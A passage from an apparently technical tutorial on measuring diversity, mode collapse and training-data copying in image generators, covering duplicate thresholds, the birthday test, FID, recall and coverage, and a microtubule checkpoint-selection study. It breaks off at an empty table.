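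A simple safeguard is to report the lowest similarity inside the largest group and look at that pair. A stricter rule counts only cliques, groups in which every image matches every other. In the example above, the largest clique has two images, not three. Carlini and colleagues (2023) used this rule in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* on sets of 500 images generated from one prompt, and treated a clique of at least 10 as a sign that the model had memorised a training image. They found that cliques gave fewer false positives than single pairs. A clique of 10 requires all 45 pairs of images to match, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

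### Setting the threshold

Different photographs of the same subject sometimes score high by chance, and the number of these false matches grows with the number of pairs. A set of 500 images has 500 × 499/2 = 124,750 pairs. If 1 in 10,000 of the pairs that aren't duplicates exceeds the threshold, the test will produce about 12 false duplicates. These could involve up to about 25 images, or 5 per cent of the set, even if the generator produced no real duplicates.

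Real images of the same class can be used to measure the false-match rate. The researcher removes any true duplicates from the real set by eye, computes the similarities of all remaining pairs, and picks a threshold that few of them exceed. Estimating a low rate takes many images. A set of 100 real images gives only 4,950 pairs, too few to estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000. A set of 1,000 gives 499,500 pairs, of which about 50 would exceed a threshold with that rate. To expect fewer than one false match among 500 generated images, the rate must be below 1 in 124,750. At that rate, only about four pairs from 1,000 real images would exceed the threshold, which leaves little data for setting it. When real images are scarce, comparing the number of matches in equal-sized real and generated sets is safer.

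The similarity threshold for near-duplicates should be based on the class being tested. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) compared images from an ImageNet generator with the training photographs, class by class. Theatre curtains, peacocks and bananas had the highest similarities, while sea lions and shopping carts had some of the lowest. Classes whose real photographs resembled each other tended to have generated images close to a training photograph (a correlation of 0.6). A threshold suited to sea lions could therefore produce many false duplicates among theatre curtains.

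A published similarity threshold is at best a starting point. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana et al., 2026) removed duplicates from a collection of more than 100 million training images. It grouped images with a similarity of at least 0.75, measured with SSCD, a feature extractor built to recognise copies. On a standard benchmark, 90 per cent of pairs above this threshold are true copies. Aubin and colleagues checked the threshold on their own data by inspecting random pairs in similarity bands 0.05 wide. Pairs above 0.75 were consistently near-duplicates, such as crops, mirror images and recoloured versions, while pairs below it were related but visibly different.

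Exceptions occurred even at much higher scores. Two unrelated bar charts drawn from the same template scored 0.92, and two pictures with the same portrait but different quotations scored 0.91. Inspecting the pairs just above the threshold is a good way to find such cases.

The 90 per cent figure also doesn't apply to a generated class, because it depends on how common true copies are. Suppose the test finds every true duplicate pair and also reports 12 false ones. If the set contains 100 true pairs, 89 per cent of the reported pairs are correct, but if it contains 5, only 29 per cent are.

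A threshold can also be so high that it misses true duplicates. One way to test for this is to crop, flip and recompress some of the real images and see whether each altered version still matches its original. The test is only partial, because a generator's near-copies may differ in other ways, such as an extra paw or a slightly different collar.

### The birthday test

*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) uses the birthday paradox to estimate how many different images a GAN can make. In a room of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is just over one half, although there are 365 possible birthdays.

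Suppose a generator chooses evenly among N distinct pictures. The second image differs from the first with probability 1 − 1/N, the third differs from both with probability 1 − 2/N, and so on. The probability that s images are all different is the product

(1 − 1/N) × (1 − 2/N) × … × (1 − (s − 1)/N)

When x is small, 1 − x is close to e^(−x). The product then becomes a single exponential, whose exponent contains the sum 1 + 2 + … + (s − 1) = s(s − 1)/2. The probability of at least one duplicate is therefore about

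1 − exp(−s(s − 1)/2N)

For N = 10,000 and s = 100, the exponent is −9,900/20,000 = −0.495, and the probability of at least one duplicate is 39 per cent. Each pair matches with probability 1/N, so the expected number of duplicate pairs is the number of pairs divided by N. For 500 images, this is 124,750/10,000, or about 12.

That is also the number of false matches in the earlier example, so a threshold with a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000 makes a generator with unlimited variety look like one that can produce only 10,000 pictures. Arora and Zhang avoided this problem by having a person check the matches. They generated a batch of images, had a computer find the 20 most similar pairs, and inspected those pairs for duplicates. They repeated the test with new batches to find the batch size at which duplicates turned up at least half the time.

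They estimated N as the square of that batch size. For faces, they trained GANs on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. Two models, DCGAN and a variant of it, reached the halfway point with batches of about 400, giving an estimate of 160,000 images. A third model, ALI, needed batches of about 1,000, giving an estimate of one million.

Squaring the batch size gives only a rough estimate of N. Setting the formula above to one half gives N = s(s − 1)/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 times the square, which lowers the estimates to about 115,000 and 720,000. Arora and Zhang also report that batches of 640 from the first two models contained duplicates 90 per cent of the time. By the same formula, N is then about 89,000, reasonably close to 115,000.

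Their test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, is more relevant to within-class diversity because they ran it on each class separately. The generator was a Stacked GAN, which takes a class label.

| Class | Batch size for duplicates more than half the time | Square of the batch size | N from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile, frog | 50 | 2,500 | 1,800 |
| Cat, truck | 100 | 10,000 | 7,100 |
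| Horse | 200 | 40,000 | 29,000 |
| Dog | 300 | 90,000 | 65,000 |
| Aeroplane, bird, deer, ship | 500 | 250,000 | 180,000 |

CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images per class, so by either estimate the generator made fewer distinct automobiles and frogs than the dataset contains. The gap between classes is too large to be explained by the coarse batch sizes, and a single estimate for the whole generator would not have shown it.

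These results concern early GANs, but the test still works for any generator. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) compared features from a face-recognition network instead of pixels and found duplicates in more than half of its batches of 250, which gives an estimate of about 60,000 distinct faces. *Do GANs learn the distribution?* (Arora, Risteski and Zhang), a later version of the original paper, adds a theoretical proof that the training objective of models like ALI, which pair the generator with an encoder, cannot rule out severe mode collapse, although such models had been expected to prevent it.

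*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) notes that a generator with continuous outputs will not produce exact duplicates, so the estimate depends on what the inspector accepts as the same picture. The inspector also sees only 20 pairs. A better similarity measure could reveal more duplicates and lower the estimate, but not raise it.

Poor image quality also makes near-duplicates harder to count. Arora and Zhang could not judge duplicates among faces from a variational autoencoder, another type of model, because the faces were blurry. Among generated bedrooms, the most similar pairs were corrupted images with the same noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 samples.

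Finding no duplicates in a small set is weak evidence of variety. If 100 images contain none, N is probably above 1,650, because a generator with fewer equally likely pictures would produce a duplicate at least 95 per cent of the time. But this result is not enough to tell whether N is 5,000 or 5 million.

### When some pictures are more likely than others

Real generators do not choose evenly. If picture k has probability pₖ, two independent images are both picture k with probability pₖ². The chance that a pair matches is the sum of these squares, Σp², and it takes the place of 1/N. The birthday test therefore estimates

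1/Σp²

If a generator makes N pictures with equal probability, Σp² = N × 1/N² = 1/N, and the estimate, 1/Σp², is N. If some pictures are more likely than others, the estimate is lower. Suppose a generator produces the same picture of a beagle 10 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among a million others. Then Σp² is almost exactly 0.1² = 0.01, and the estimate is about 100, although the generator can make 1,000,001 pictures. The order-2 Vendi Score has the same form, with eigenvalues in place of probabilities.

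Arora and Zhang discuss a case like this one and accept that the test would find duplicates in as few as 20 images, but argue that such an uneven generator has failed anyway. That is fair for a test of mode collapse, but it means that their figure of 160,000 is an effective number, not an upper limit on how many different faces the model could produce.

When a set contains several duplicates, dividing the total number of pairs by the number of duplicate pairs gives a more direct estimate than the batch size does. With 12 duplicate pairs among 124,750, the estimate is about 10,400. If all pictures are about equally likely, the number of duplicate pairs varies by roughly its square root, here 3.5, so the estimate is uncertain by almost 30 per cent. One common picture makes the count much more variable, because 10 copies of it add 45 duplicate pairs. Looking at the groups of duplicates shows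 which case applies.

### Measuring how images crowd around an anchor

Duplicate counts depend on a sharp cut-off. With a similarity threshold of 0.90, a pair at 0.91 counts fully and a pair at 0.89 does not count at all. Wu and colleagues proposed a method in 2021 that instead gives more weight to closer images. It needs only samples from the generator, not its training data or weights.

The researchers generate a face, called the anchor, and measure how densely other generated faces crowd around it. A face-recognition network supplies the feature vectors, and a formula converts the distance d between two faces (their angle divided by 180 degrees) into a closeness:

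closeness = (e^(θ − d) − 1)/(e^θ − 1), or 0 if d is greater than θ

Here θ is the largest distance at which two images could plausibly show the same person. Identical faces have a closeness of 1. If a is the average closeness of the anchor to all the sampled faces, the collapse score is

1/(1 − log a)

The score is 1 if every sampled face is identical to the anchor, and it falls towards 0 as fewer sampled faces lie near the anchor. Because of the logarithm, the score is not proportional to the average closeness. With natural logarithms, an average closeness of 0.1 gives a score of 0.30, and 0.5 gives 0.59.

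Wu and colleagues trained StyleGAN on portraits of celebrities, then sampled 10,000 anchor faces and a million other faces from it. They looked for the worst anchor, the one with the most neighbours within a fixed distance. It scored 0.62, compared with 0.35 for a random anchor. Its 80 nearest neighbours were almost identical to it, while the random anchor's neighbours were quite diverse.

The gap between the two scores is partly due to the search, because the most crowded of 10,000 anchors will be more crowded than a random one in any generator. The near-identical neighbours are stronger evidence of mode collapse than the gap. Scores for real faces would show how much crowding to expect, but the method is designed to work without real images.

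Wu and colleagues tested whether the score responds to repetition. They assembled 18,000 faces of different people, 6,000 from each of three racial groups, then made a second training set by adding 1,000 copies of one face from each group. They trained a StyleGAN on each set. The worst anchor scored 0.59 for the first model and 0.81 for the second, while Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common measure of how closely generated images match real ones, barely changed (15.36 against 15.93). However, the repetition came from the training data, so the second model may simply have learned to reproduce it.

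To look for the cause of the crowding, the researchers balanced the training set by race and gender, retrained the model ten times from different random starts, and changed the resolution. The crowding persisted in each case, but its degree depended on the model. Across four resolutions, the worst anchor scored between 0.63 and 0.65 for StyleGAN and between 0.74 and 0.78 for an older GAN.

The method depends on a network that can tell individuals apart. Such networks exist for faces and vehicles, and Wu and colleagues trained others for birds and flowers. A test of generated beagles would need a network that distinguishes one beagle from another, and the test would still not detect a problem if different dogs always sat on the same lawn.

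Crowding can also be too mild for any sensible duplicate threshold to detect. *On the Collapse Errors Induced by the Deterministic Sampler for Diffusion Models* (2025) compared diffusion models that add fresh noise during denoising with models that do not. Without the fresh noise, generated images looked good, but their nearest neighbours shared their background colour, gender and direction of gaze more often than the nearest neighbours of real images did. These images were still different enough that they would not have been counted as duplicates.

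### Copy-detection features

Researchers check whether a generator copies its training data by searching the training set for the closest match to each generated image. Features trained for classification are poorly suited to this search because they place all images of beagles close together. A copy detector should place two versions of the same photograph close together and images of different beagles farther apart.

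Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, built SSCD to find copies of images. They made two altered versions of each photograph by cropping, blurring, recolouring or adding text and emoji, then trained the network to give the two versions similar vectors and other photographs different ones. A second part of the training objective pushed each vector away from its nearest neighbour among the other photographs. As they strengthened this push, the vectors became worse for classification but better for finding copies.

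SSCD scored 61.5 out of 100 on a benchmark with a million reference images and 50,000 queries, of which 10,000 were true copies. SimCLR, the general-purpose method SSCD builds on, scored 13.1. The score measures how well one fixed threshold separates copies from other pairs.

An adjustment raised SSCD's score to 72.5. It takes each query's average similarity to its closest matches in a separate background collection and subtracts a multiple of that average from all the query's similarity scores. Suppose two generated beagles each have a similarity of 0.80 to some training photograph. If the first averages 0.70 with its nearest background images and the second averages 0.40, then with a multiple of 1 their adjusted scores are 0.10 and 0.40. The second match is more suspicious because that beagle resembles little else. But the adjustment can hide true copies of images that resemble the background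 collection.

Pizzi and colleagues note that SSCD mostly ignores text, may treat two photographs of the same landmark as copies, and can miss a copied object that fills only a small part of the picture. The last weakness matters because generators do copy parts of images. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models may reproduce a template or only one region of a training image. The paper's own measure is the highest SSCD similarity to any reference image.

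### Searching the training set

Searching the training set for copies can again produce false matches because it involves many comparisons. Checking 500 generated beagle images against 1,000 training photographs means comparing 500,000 pairs, so a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000 would wrongly flag 50 pairs as copies.

Somepalli and colleagues therefore compared the results with a baseline. They found the closest training image to each generated image, then the closest other training image to each of a random sample of training images. If the generated images are closer to their matches than the sampled training images are to theirs, the generator is copying.

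Most outputs of a diffusion model trained on 300 celebrity faces were extremely similar to a training image. With 3,000 faces, copies still occurred but were infrequent, and with the full collection, the distributions for generated and real images largely overlapped. The baseline is slightly lenient because duplicates within the training set raise its similarity to itself. Photographs not used in training would make a cleaner baseline.

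Two further results show why the cut-off matters. For the ImageNet generator, which made 1,000 images in each of 100 classes, the highest similarity never exceeded 0.65. On inspection, the closest matches were very similar but never exact copies. Stable Diffusion 1.4 made 9,000 images from captions in its training data. About 170 of them, or 1.88 per cent, had an SSCD similarity above 0.5, the level above which there was a significant amount of copying. The true rate is probably higher, because the search covered less than 0.6 per cent of the training images.

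None of the 9,000 images matched the photograph whose caption was the prompt. Checking only that photograph would have found no copying, so the search needs to cover as much of the training set as possible.

Another approach adapts the cut-off to each image. *Quantifying the Ease of Reproducing Training Data in Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out the rule that Carlini and colleagues used for models trained on CIFAR-10:

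ratio = (distance to the training image) / (α × average distance to the n nearest training images)

where α is a constant that the researcher chooses. A low ratio means that one training image is much closer than the others. With α = 0.5, a generated picture at distance 2 from one photograph and at an average distance of 8 from its nearest neighbours has a ratio of 0.5. If the neighbours average 2.5, the ratio is 1.6, and the picture merely lies in a crowded region. Carlini and colleagues generated about a million images from 16 models and identified 1,280 memorised training images in this way.

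The rule can overlook a photograph that appears many times in the training set, because all its copies are equally close. Removing duplicates from the training set before the search avoids this. SSCD scores for the best matches can also be similar when the photographs are different. In an example from *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026), the three best matches scored 0.386, 0.352 and 0.342, which leaves no obvious place for a cut-off.

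Rare copying is hard to find by sampling. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) added images to small training sets in different numbers of copies. Images present at least 16 times all appeared in the output, but those present up to four times appeared at most 0.25 times per 100,000 samples, so a search through 1,000 generated images would almost certainly miss them.

### Why one check can fail and the other pass

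Arora and Zhang's GANs failed the duplicate check, but not because they copied training images. The training images closest to the duplicates looked quite different from them.

A generator that just returns its training photographs can pass the duplicate check only if the training set is large. If it returns each of 100,000 photographs equally often, a set of 500 images would contain about one duplicate pair. With 1,000 photographs, the set would contain about 125 duplicate pairs, and the generator would fail both checks.

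Both checks are likely to fail when a class has very few training images. In *Contrastive Conditional—Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model*, Chen, Villa and colleagues (2025) studied generators trained on collections with some rare classes, such as red wine with 13 photographs. They observed that the generated images of a rare class clustered around its few training images. The same can happen after repeated training on generated images. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* reports that, besides growing more repetitive, later models increasingly copied their training images. The average distance from a generated image to its nearest training image fell almost exponentially from one round to the next.

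Repetition and copying often coincide in diffusion models, so some researchers use repetition as a sign of copying. Carlini and colleagues, for example, looked for cliques of near-identical images generated from the same prompt. This is a sensible way to choose prompts for a training-set search.

Repetition can also be specific to one model and one prompt. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the mean pairwise SSCD similarity of four images per prompt, each generated from a different seed. Prompts that gave nearly identical images on Stable Diffusion 1.4 gave much more varied ones on version 2.1, and vice versa. The researchers then trained four small models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seeds. The inputs that caused the strongest repetition in one model did not cause it to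 the same degree in the others. A duplicate count for one version of a generator is therefore a poor guide to the next version, even if the training data stay the same.

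## Comparing generated images with real images of the same class

A high similarity score can be right for a narrow class, as with the brain scans that Khader and colleagues tested. *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy* (Koddenbrock, Rapp and colleagues, 2026) also reports a mean pairwise similarity of 0.88 for real microscope images of microtubules. If a generator's images scored 0.45 on the same scale, they would probably show something other than microtubules.

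Bad images can lower the mean pairwise similarity. Suppose a generator makes 100 images of beagles. Seventy are near copies with a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and the other 30 are noise with a similarity of 0 to every other image. The mean pairwise similarity is 0.46, and a varied set of real beagle images could easily have the same average.

The reference set must be varied. If all the real beagles come from one kennel, a generator that produces only beagles from that kennel will match them well. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, studied a related problem in institutions such as hospitals, which may have only a small and skewed set of real data. They simulated a model that trains repeatedly on its own output together with all earlier data. In theory, the spread of the data settles at a stable level if the model keeps all its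 samples. When they kept only the samples closest to a fixed target, the spread shrank towards zero. Their result concerns repeated training, but choosing a generator by its closeness to a narrow reference set risks the same bias.

### Fréchet inception distance

The most common comparison with real images is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It reduces each set of feature vectors to a mean μ and a covariance matrix C, a table that records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With r for real and g for generated,

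FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + trace(Cr + Cg − 2(CrCg)^(1/2))

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID is 0 when the means and covariances match, and lower values are better. The original version uses Inception features, but the formula works with any extractor. For a single feature, it simplifies to

FID = (difference between the means)² + (difference between the standard deviations)²

Suppose that this feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 among real photographs of beagles.

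| Generator | Mean | Standard deviation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic beagles with half the real spread | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Full spread, but every image is shifted away from the real ones | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Too much spread, including distorted dogs | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Only two pictures, at −2 and 2, equally often | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The first three generators have different faults but the same FID. For this reason, *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh et al., 2020) argues for measuring realism and variety separately.

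The fourth generator has collapsed to two pictures and gets a perfect score. Dombrowski and colleagues note more generally that a generator that can reproduce only some of its training images may still have a low FID if those images have roughly the same mean and covariance as the full set. With more features, a perfect score requires more pictures. Inception gives 2,048 features, and if all of them vary independently to some degree, a generator needs at least 2,049 different pictures to match the covariance exactly.

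FID is a poor test for a single class because it needs many images. Researchers usually generate about 50,000 to get a reliable value. A covariance matrix estimated from only 100 images misses most of the directions in which FID's 2,048 features can vary, so even the FID between two sets of 100 real beagle photographs would be well above 0.

### Recall and coverage

Recall and coverage both estimate how much of the real variety a generator reaches. Naeem and colleagues proposed coverage, which takes four steps:

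1. For each real image, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other real images.
2. Draw a ball around the real image with that distance as its radius.
3. Count the real image as covered if at least one generated image lies inside its ball.
4. Divide the number of covered images by the number of real images.

Recall is an older metric that uses balls around the generated images instead. Each ball's radius is the distance from its generated image to the k-th nearest other generated image, and recall is the share of real images that lie inside at least one ball.

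Suppose one feature places eight real images of beagles on a line. Four images of sitting beagles are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and four of running beagles are at 10, 11, 12 and 13. With k = 1, the ball around each real image has a radius of 1. A generator makes four images, all of sitting beagles, at 0.4, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.6.

The ball around the real image at 0 extends from −1 to 1 and contains the generated image at 0.4, so this real image is covered. The balls around 1, 2 and 3 also contain generated images, but those around the running beagles contain none, so coverage is 4/8 = 0.5. The balls around the generated images have radii of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. Together they contain all the sitting beagles and none of the running ones, so recall is also 0.5.

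Now suppose the generator also makes one distorted image at 20. Its nearest generated neighbour is 17.4 away, at 2.6, so its ball stretches from 2.6 to 37.4 and contains every running beagle. Recall rises to 1, although the generator still cannot make a running beagle. Coverage stays at 0.5 because no real ball reaches 20.

Coverage has the opposite weakness, in that it can miss copies. With k = 3, the real balls around 0, 1, 2 and 3 have radii of 3, 2, 2 and 3. If a generator makes only a single picture, at 1.5, that picture falls in all four balls and coverage is 0.5, the same as for the generator with four different sitting beagles. Recall handles this case better because identical images are at distance 0 from each other, so the balls around them have radius 0 and recall is 0. High coverage with very low recall is therefore a reason to count duplicates.

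Even a perfect generator does not reach a coverage of exactly 1. To see why, rank all the other images, real and generated, by their distance from one real image. That image remains uncovered only if its k nearest neighbours are all real. When the two sets have the same size and the same distribution, each neighbour is real with a probability of about one half, so

expected coverage ≈ 1 − (1/2)^k

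This is 0.97 for k = 5, the usual choice, but only 0.5 for k = 1. In tests on real photographs, Dombrowski and colleagues found that coverage levelled off at 0.97 and fell to very low values when they set k to 1.

The sizes of the sets matter just as much. With 1,000 real images and 100 from a perfect generator, each neighbour is real with probability 10/11, so the expected coverage for k = 5 is only 1 − (10/11)^5 = 0.38, which a researcher could mistake for mode collapse. The simplest remedy is to use equal numbers of real and generated images and to compute the coverage of a second set of real images for comparison.

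### The Image Retrieval Score and the Mode Collapse Entropy Score

Dombrowski and colleagues measure diversity by finding the closest real image in the training set for each generated image. The Image Retrieval Score (IRS) is the number of different training images found, divided by the size of the training set. If the training set has 1,000 beagle photographs and every generated beagle is closest to the same one, the score is 0.001.

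Some repeats occur by chance. A generator that chose evenly among 1,000 training photographs would find about 95 different ones with 100 images. The researchers therefore estimate what the score would be with unlimited sampling. They assume that the generator can reach s training images, all equally likely, and choose the value of s that makes the observed count most probable. The probability that n generated images find exactly k different training images is

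G(n, k) × s! / ((s − k)! × sⁿ)

G(n, k) is the number of ways to divide n images into k non-empty groups. s!/(s − k)! is the number of ways to give each group a different training image, and sⁿ is the number of possible outcomes.

Suppose that 100 generated images of beagles match 60 different training photographs out of 1,000. The most probable value of s is 88, which gives a score of 0.088. The final step divides this by the score of new real photographs, because feature extractors match even real images to too few training photographs. If 100 new photographs of beagles match 80 different training photographs, s is 213 and their score is 0.213. The adjusted score is 0.088/0.213 = 0.41, so the generator has about 41 per cent of the real variety. Simply dividing 60 by 80 would give 75 per cent, which greatly understates the loss of variety.

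To test the score, Dombrowski and colleagues removed classes from a set of real ImageNet photographs and checked whether each measure fell in proportion. IRS closely followed the share of remaining classes, though it was slightly too high in the middle of the range. Coverage also followed it but was much too high when few classes remained, and recall never rose above about 0.8. This test concerns missing classes, while the evidence for variety within a class comes from a toy example with two-dimensional points. When the researchers removed subgroups from each class in that example, the score again stayed close to the true value.

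They then scored generators trained on ImageNet. The table shows four of them, including the smallest model and the best-scoring one from the EDM-2 family.

| Generator | FID | Coverage | Vendi Score | Adjusted IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM-2-XS | 3.79 | 0.95 | 72.4 | 0.46 |
| EDM-2-XL | 2.92 | 0.97 | 83.2 | 0.77 |
| LDM-256 | 26.09 | 0.83 | 126.9 | 0.16 |
| DiT-XL/2-512 | 22.99 | 0.86 | 129.0 | 0.21 |

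No generator exceeded 0.77. The two EDM-2 models have nearly the same coverage and are less than one point apart on FID, but their IRS values differ greatly. Part of that contrast may come from the features, since IRS used a network called SwAV and the other measures used Inception.

The Vendi Score ranks the generators in nearly the opposite order, probably because every score covers all 1,000 classes at once. A generator that makes a very typical image of each class keeps the classes far apart, which raises the Vendi Score even if the images within each class are repetitive. To measure variety within classes, a researcher has to compute the scores one class at a time.

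An experiment on heart ultrasound comes closer to a single-class comparison. The training set held 7,465 videos. New real frames matched 1,159 different training videos, for a score of 86 per cent (confidence interval 75 to 100 per cent). Generated frames matched 692, for a score of 12.3 per cent. Dividing the generated score by the real score gives an estimate that the generator had 14.3 per cent of the real variety.

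The kind of variety the score measures depends on the reference set. For several occupations, the researchers built a reference set with equal numbers of men and women by specifying the gender in prompts to the text-to-image model DeepFloyd. When they left gender out of the prompt, the model's images had only about 50 per cent of the diversity of the balanced set, as they would if one gender were missing. For the prompt "human", the model generated only women.

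IRS also has weaknesses. Every generated image has a closest training image, however far away, so distorted images could raise the score if they are closest to different photographs. A generator that has memorised its training set gets a perfect score. The adjusted score can also exceed 1, which is impossible for a share of the real variety. It reached 1.51 on a set of faces when the researchers steered a generator with the features of real training images.

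The Mode Collapse Entropy (MCE) score is also meant to measure lost variety on realistic data. In *Quantifying Generative Stability*, Duym, Oramas Mogrovejo and Anwar (2025) argue that existing tests of mode collapse rely too heavily on artificial data and simple composites of handwritten digits. They trained three small GANs with different batch sizes (the number of images per training step) and stopped training each one at a similar FID.

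| Batch size | FID | MCE-P | MCE-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.81 | 0.0955 | 0.0005 |
| 64 | 92.32 | 0.2001 | 0.0142 |
| 128 | 93.11 | 0.2280 | 0.0336 |

The two versions of the score, MCE-P and MCE-C, separate the models far more than FID does. Between batch sizes 64 and 128, FID changes by less than 1 per cent while MCE-C more than doubles. Duym and colleagues acknowledge that the images are far from perfect. Results from three poor GANs show that the score responds to something FID misses, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform on a modern generator.

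### Criticism and a proposed repair

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of measures, each with one measure of realism and one of diversity, on simple artificial data for which they knew the right answer. All of the measures failed many of the checks. Of the 14 checks of whether a diversity measure behaved as intended, recall and coverage each passed 5, and probabilistic recall, a variant of recall, passed the most, with 7.

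Some of the checks resemble a loss of variety within a class. In one, the real data formed ten clusters, and the researchers gradually reduced the share of generated points in nine of them, as a generator might produce rare poses less and less often. Coverage passed this check and recall failed. In another, they changed only the width of the generated distribution, from much too narrow to much too wide. Coverage failed this check, while recall behaved as intended but did not stay close to its ideal values. The check they call "mode collapse" tests for a different fault, in which the generator spreads one broad cluster over two separate real ones.

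Every measure failed when real and generated data differed in one feature and matched in many others, because the matching features contribute most of the distance between points. In the researchers' example, each feature has a standard deviation of 1, and the generated data are shifted by 6 in one feature. The average squared distance between two real points is twice the number of features, and the shift adds 36 to this average when one of the points is generated. The shift therefore raises the average squared distance from 4 to 40 with two features, but only from 2,002 to 2,038 with 1,001 features, which increases the distance itself by less than 1 per cent. Generated beagles that all face left but otherwise vary normally could escape detection in the same way if their direction affects only a few features.

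Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current measure can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms, and that researchers should check how dataset size affects their results. Where several measures suit the purpose, they advise computing all of them to see whether the results agree.

One objection is that real images look nothing like these artificial data. The researchers reply that a measure that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complex ones. That is reasonable, but the criteria were strict. A measure usually had to meet them in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions, and many checks required values within 0.05 of the ideal. A failed check shows that a measure can mislead, but not how often it does so on photographs. Two of the checks also concern problems typical of tabular data and matter little for images.

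Plain coverage gives a real image full credit if even one generated image is in its ball. In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) propose Clipped Coverage, which counts the generated images in the ball, divides by k, and caps the result at 1. With k = 5, a real image with two generated images in its ball contributes 0.4, and one with 20 contributes 1. If a generator rarely makes running beagles, the score falls even though a few appear.

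To make the score easier to interpret, the researchers calculate the average they would expect if a given share of the generated images were good and the rest lay outside every ball. They then report the share whose expected average matches the measured one. A score of 0.4 means that the set covers the real images as well as a mixture of 40 per cent real images and 60 per cent useless ones would, though 60 per cent of the generated images need not be bad.

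When Salvy and colleagues gradually replaced small photographs with noise, Clipped Coverage was the only coverage measure whose score fell linearly. They also report that it did well on the checks by Räisä and colleagues. They acknowledge that their tests are not exhaustive, that the score does not measure memorisation, and that the choice of feature extractor is still an open question.

Clipping does not solve the problem of copies. In the earlier example with k = 3, eight copies of the picture at 1.5 put eight generated images into each of the four balls around the sitting beagles. Each ball gets full credit, and the average before conversion is 0.5, the same as for eight different sitting beagles. Coverage measures which real images have generated neighbours, so it needs to be used with a second metric that compares the generated images with each other.

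### Choosing between versions of a microtubule generator

Koddenbrock and colleagues combined these two comparisons to choose among checkpoints (saved versions) of a diffusion model. The model generates microscope images of microtubules for training a segmenter, a network that traces the filaments. Experts need minutes to trace a real image by hand. The model turns a mask, a black-and-white drawing of where the filaments run, into a realistic image, so each generated image already has a tracing.

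The mask fixes the position of the filaments, much as a prompt fixes the subject of a picture. The generator determines the texture, brightness and background, which can collapse. The researchers had 309 hand-traced images from 75 recordings made in two laboratories. They cut the training images into 2,961 tiles and saved 200 checkpoints during training.

The researchers generated 200 images for each checkpoint and computed two similarities from DINOv2 features. The first, a measure of realism, is the average cosine similarity between each generated image and its ten nearest real images. The second is the mean pairwise similarity among the generated images, and its target is the value for real images, 0.88. A third measure compared the colours of generated and real images. The researchers scaled each result from 0 for the worst checkpoint to 1 for the best and combined the three with a geometric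 mean, the cube root of their product, so that two good scores cannot easily make up for a bad one. A checkpoint with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.43, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.63.

The similarity to real images reached about 0.97 after 100 of the 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and then hardly changed. It did not separate good checkpoints from bad ones. An early checkpoint with blurry images and no visible filaments and a late one with almost uniform texture both scored 0.98, while a realistic and varied checkpoint between them scored 0.97. The mean pairwise similarity was close to that of real images for the good checkpoint and too high for both bad ones.

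The researchers used the combined score to select the checkpoint from epoch 315. They compared it with the last checkpoint and with SynthMT, an older program that draws microtubule images from a set of parameters. They then trained segmenters on images from each source and tested them on real images. The segmenter score measures how well the predicted filaments overlap with those traced by hand. A perfect score is 1, and human experts score about 0.80 when compared with each other.

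| Source of images | Similarity to nearest real images | Mean pairwise similarity | FID in DINOv2 features | Segmenter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | – | 0.88 | – | 0.66 |
| Selected checkpoint | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Last checkpoint | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| SynthMT | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

The last checkpoint had half the FID of the selected one, but its images were less varied and much less useful for training. The rise in similarity from 0.89 for the selected checkpoint to 0.93 for the last one reflects a large loss of variety. When the similarities are converted to average squared distances, real images score 0.24, the selected checkpoint 0.22 and the last one 0.14. By this measure, the last checkpoint had lost about 40 per cent of the real spread.

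FID does not always improve when a generator collapses. Late in training, it was flat and noisy while diversity fell, so it could not be used to detect the decline. In a separate run with only 50 hand-traced images, the generator's mean pairwise similarity was 0.97 and its FID was worse, at 0.17 against 0.11 for the selected checkpoint on the same masks. The generated images' similarity to real images was 0.98, the highest of any run.

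The researchers also asked 11 experts to pick the real image from pairs of one real and one generated image. The experts were right in 56 of 110 trials, or 50.9 per cent, which is no better than guessing. This confirms that single images from the selected checkpoint look real, but not that they are varied, because a collapsed generator with one excellent texture might pass the same test. The researchers then used Carlini and colleagues' distance ratio to compare 40,000 generated images from all checkpoints with 278 training images. None came close to the threshold for a copy, so near-exact copying does not explain the realism.

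The segmenter scores are medians over only four folds, each a separate split of the recordings into training and test sets. The selected checkpoint still beat the last one in every fold.

| Training images | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
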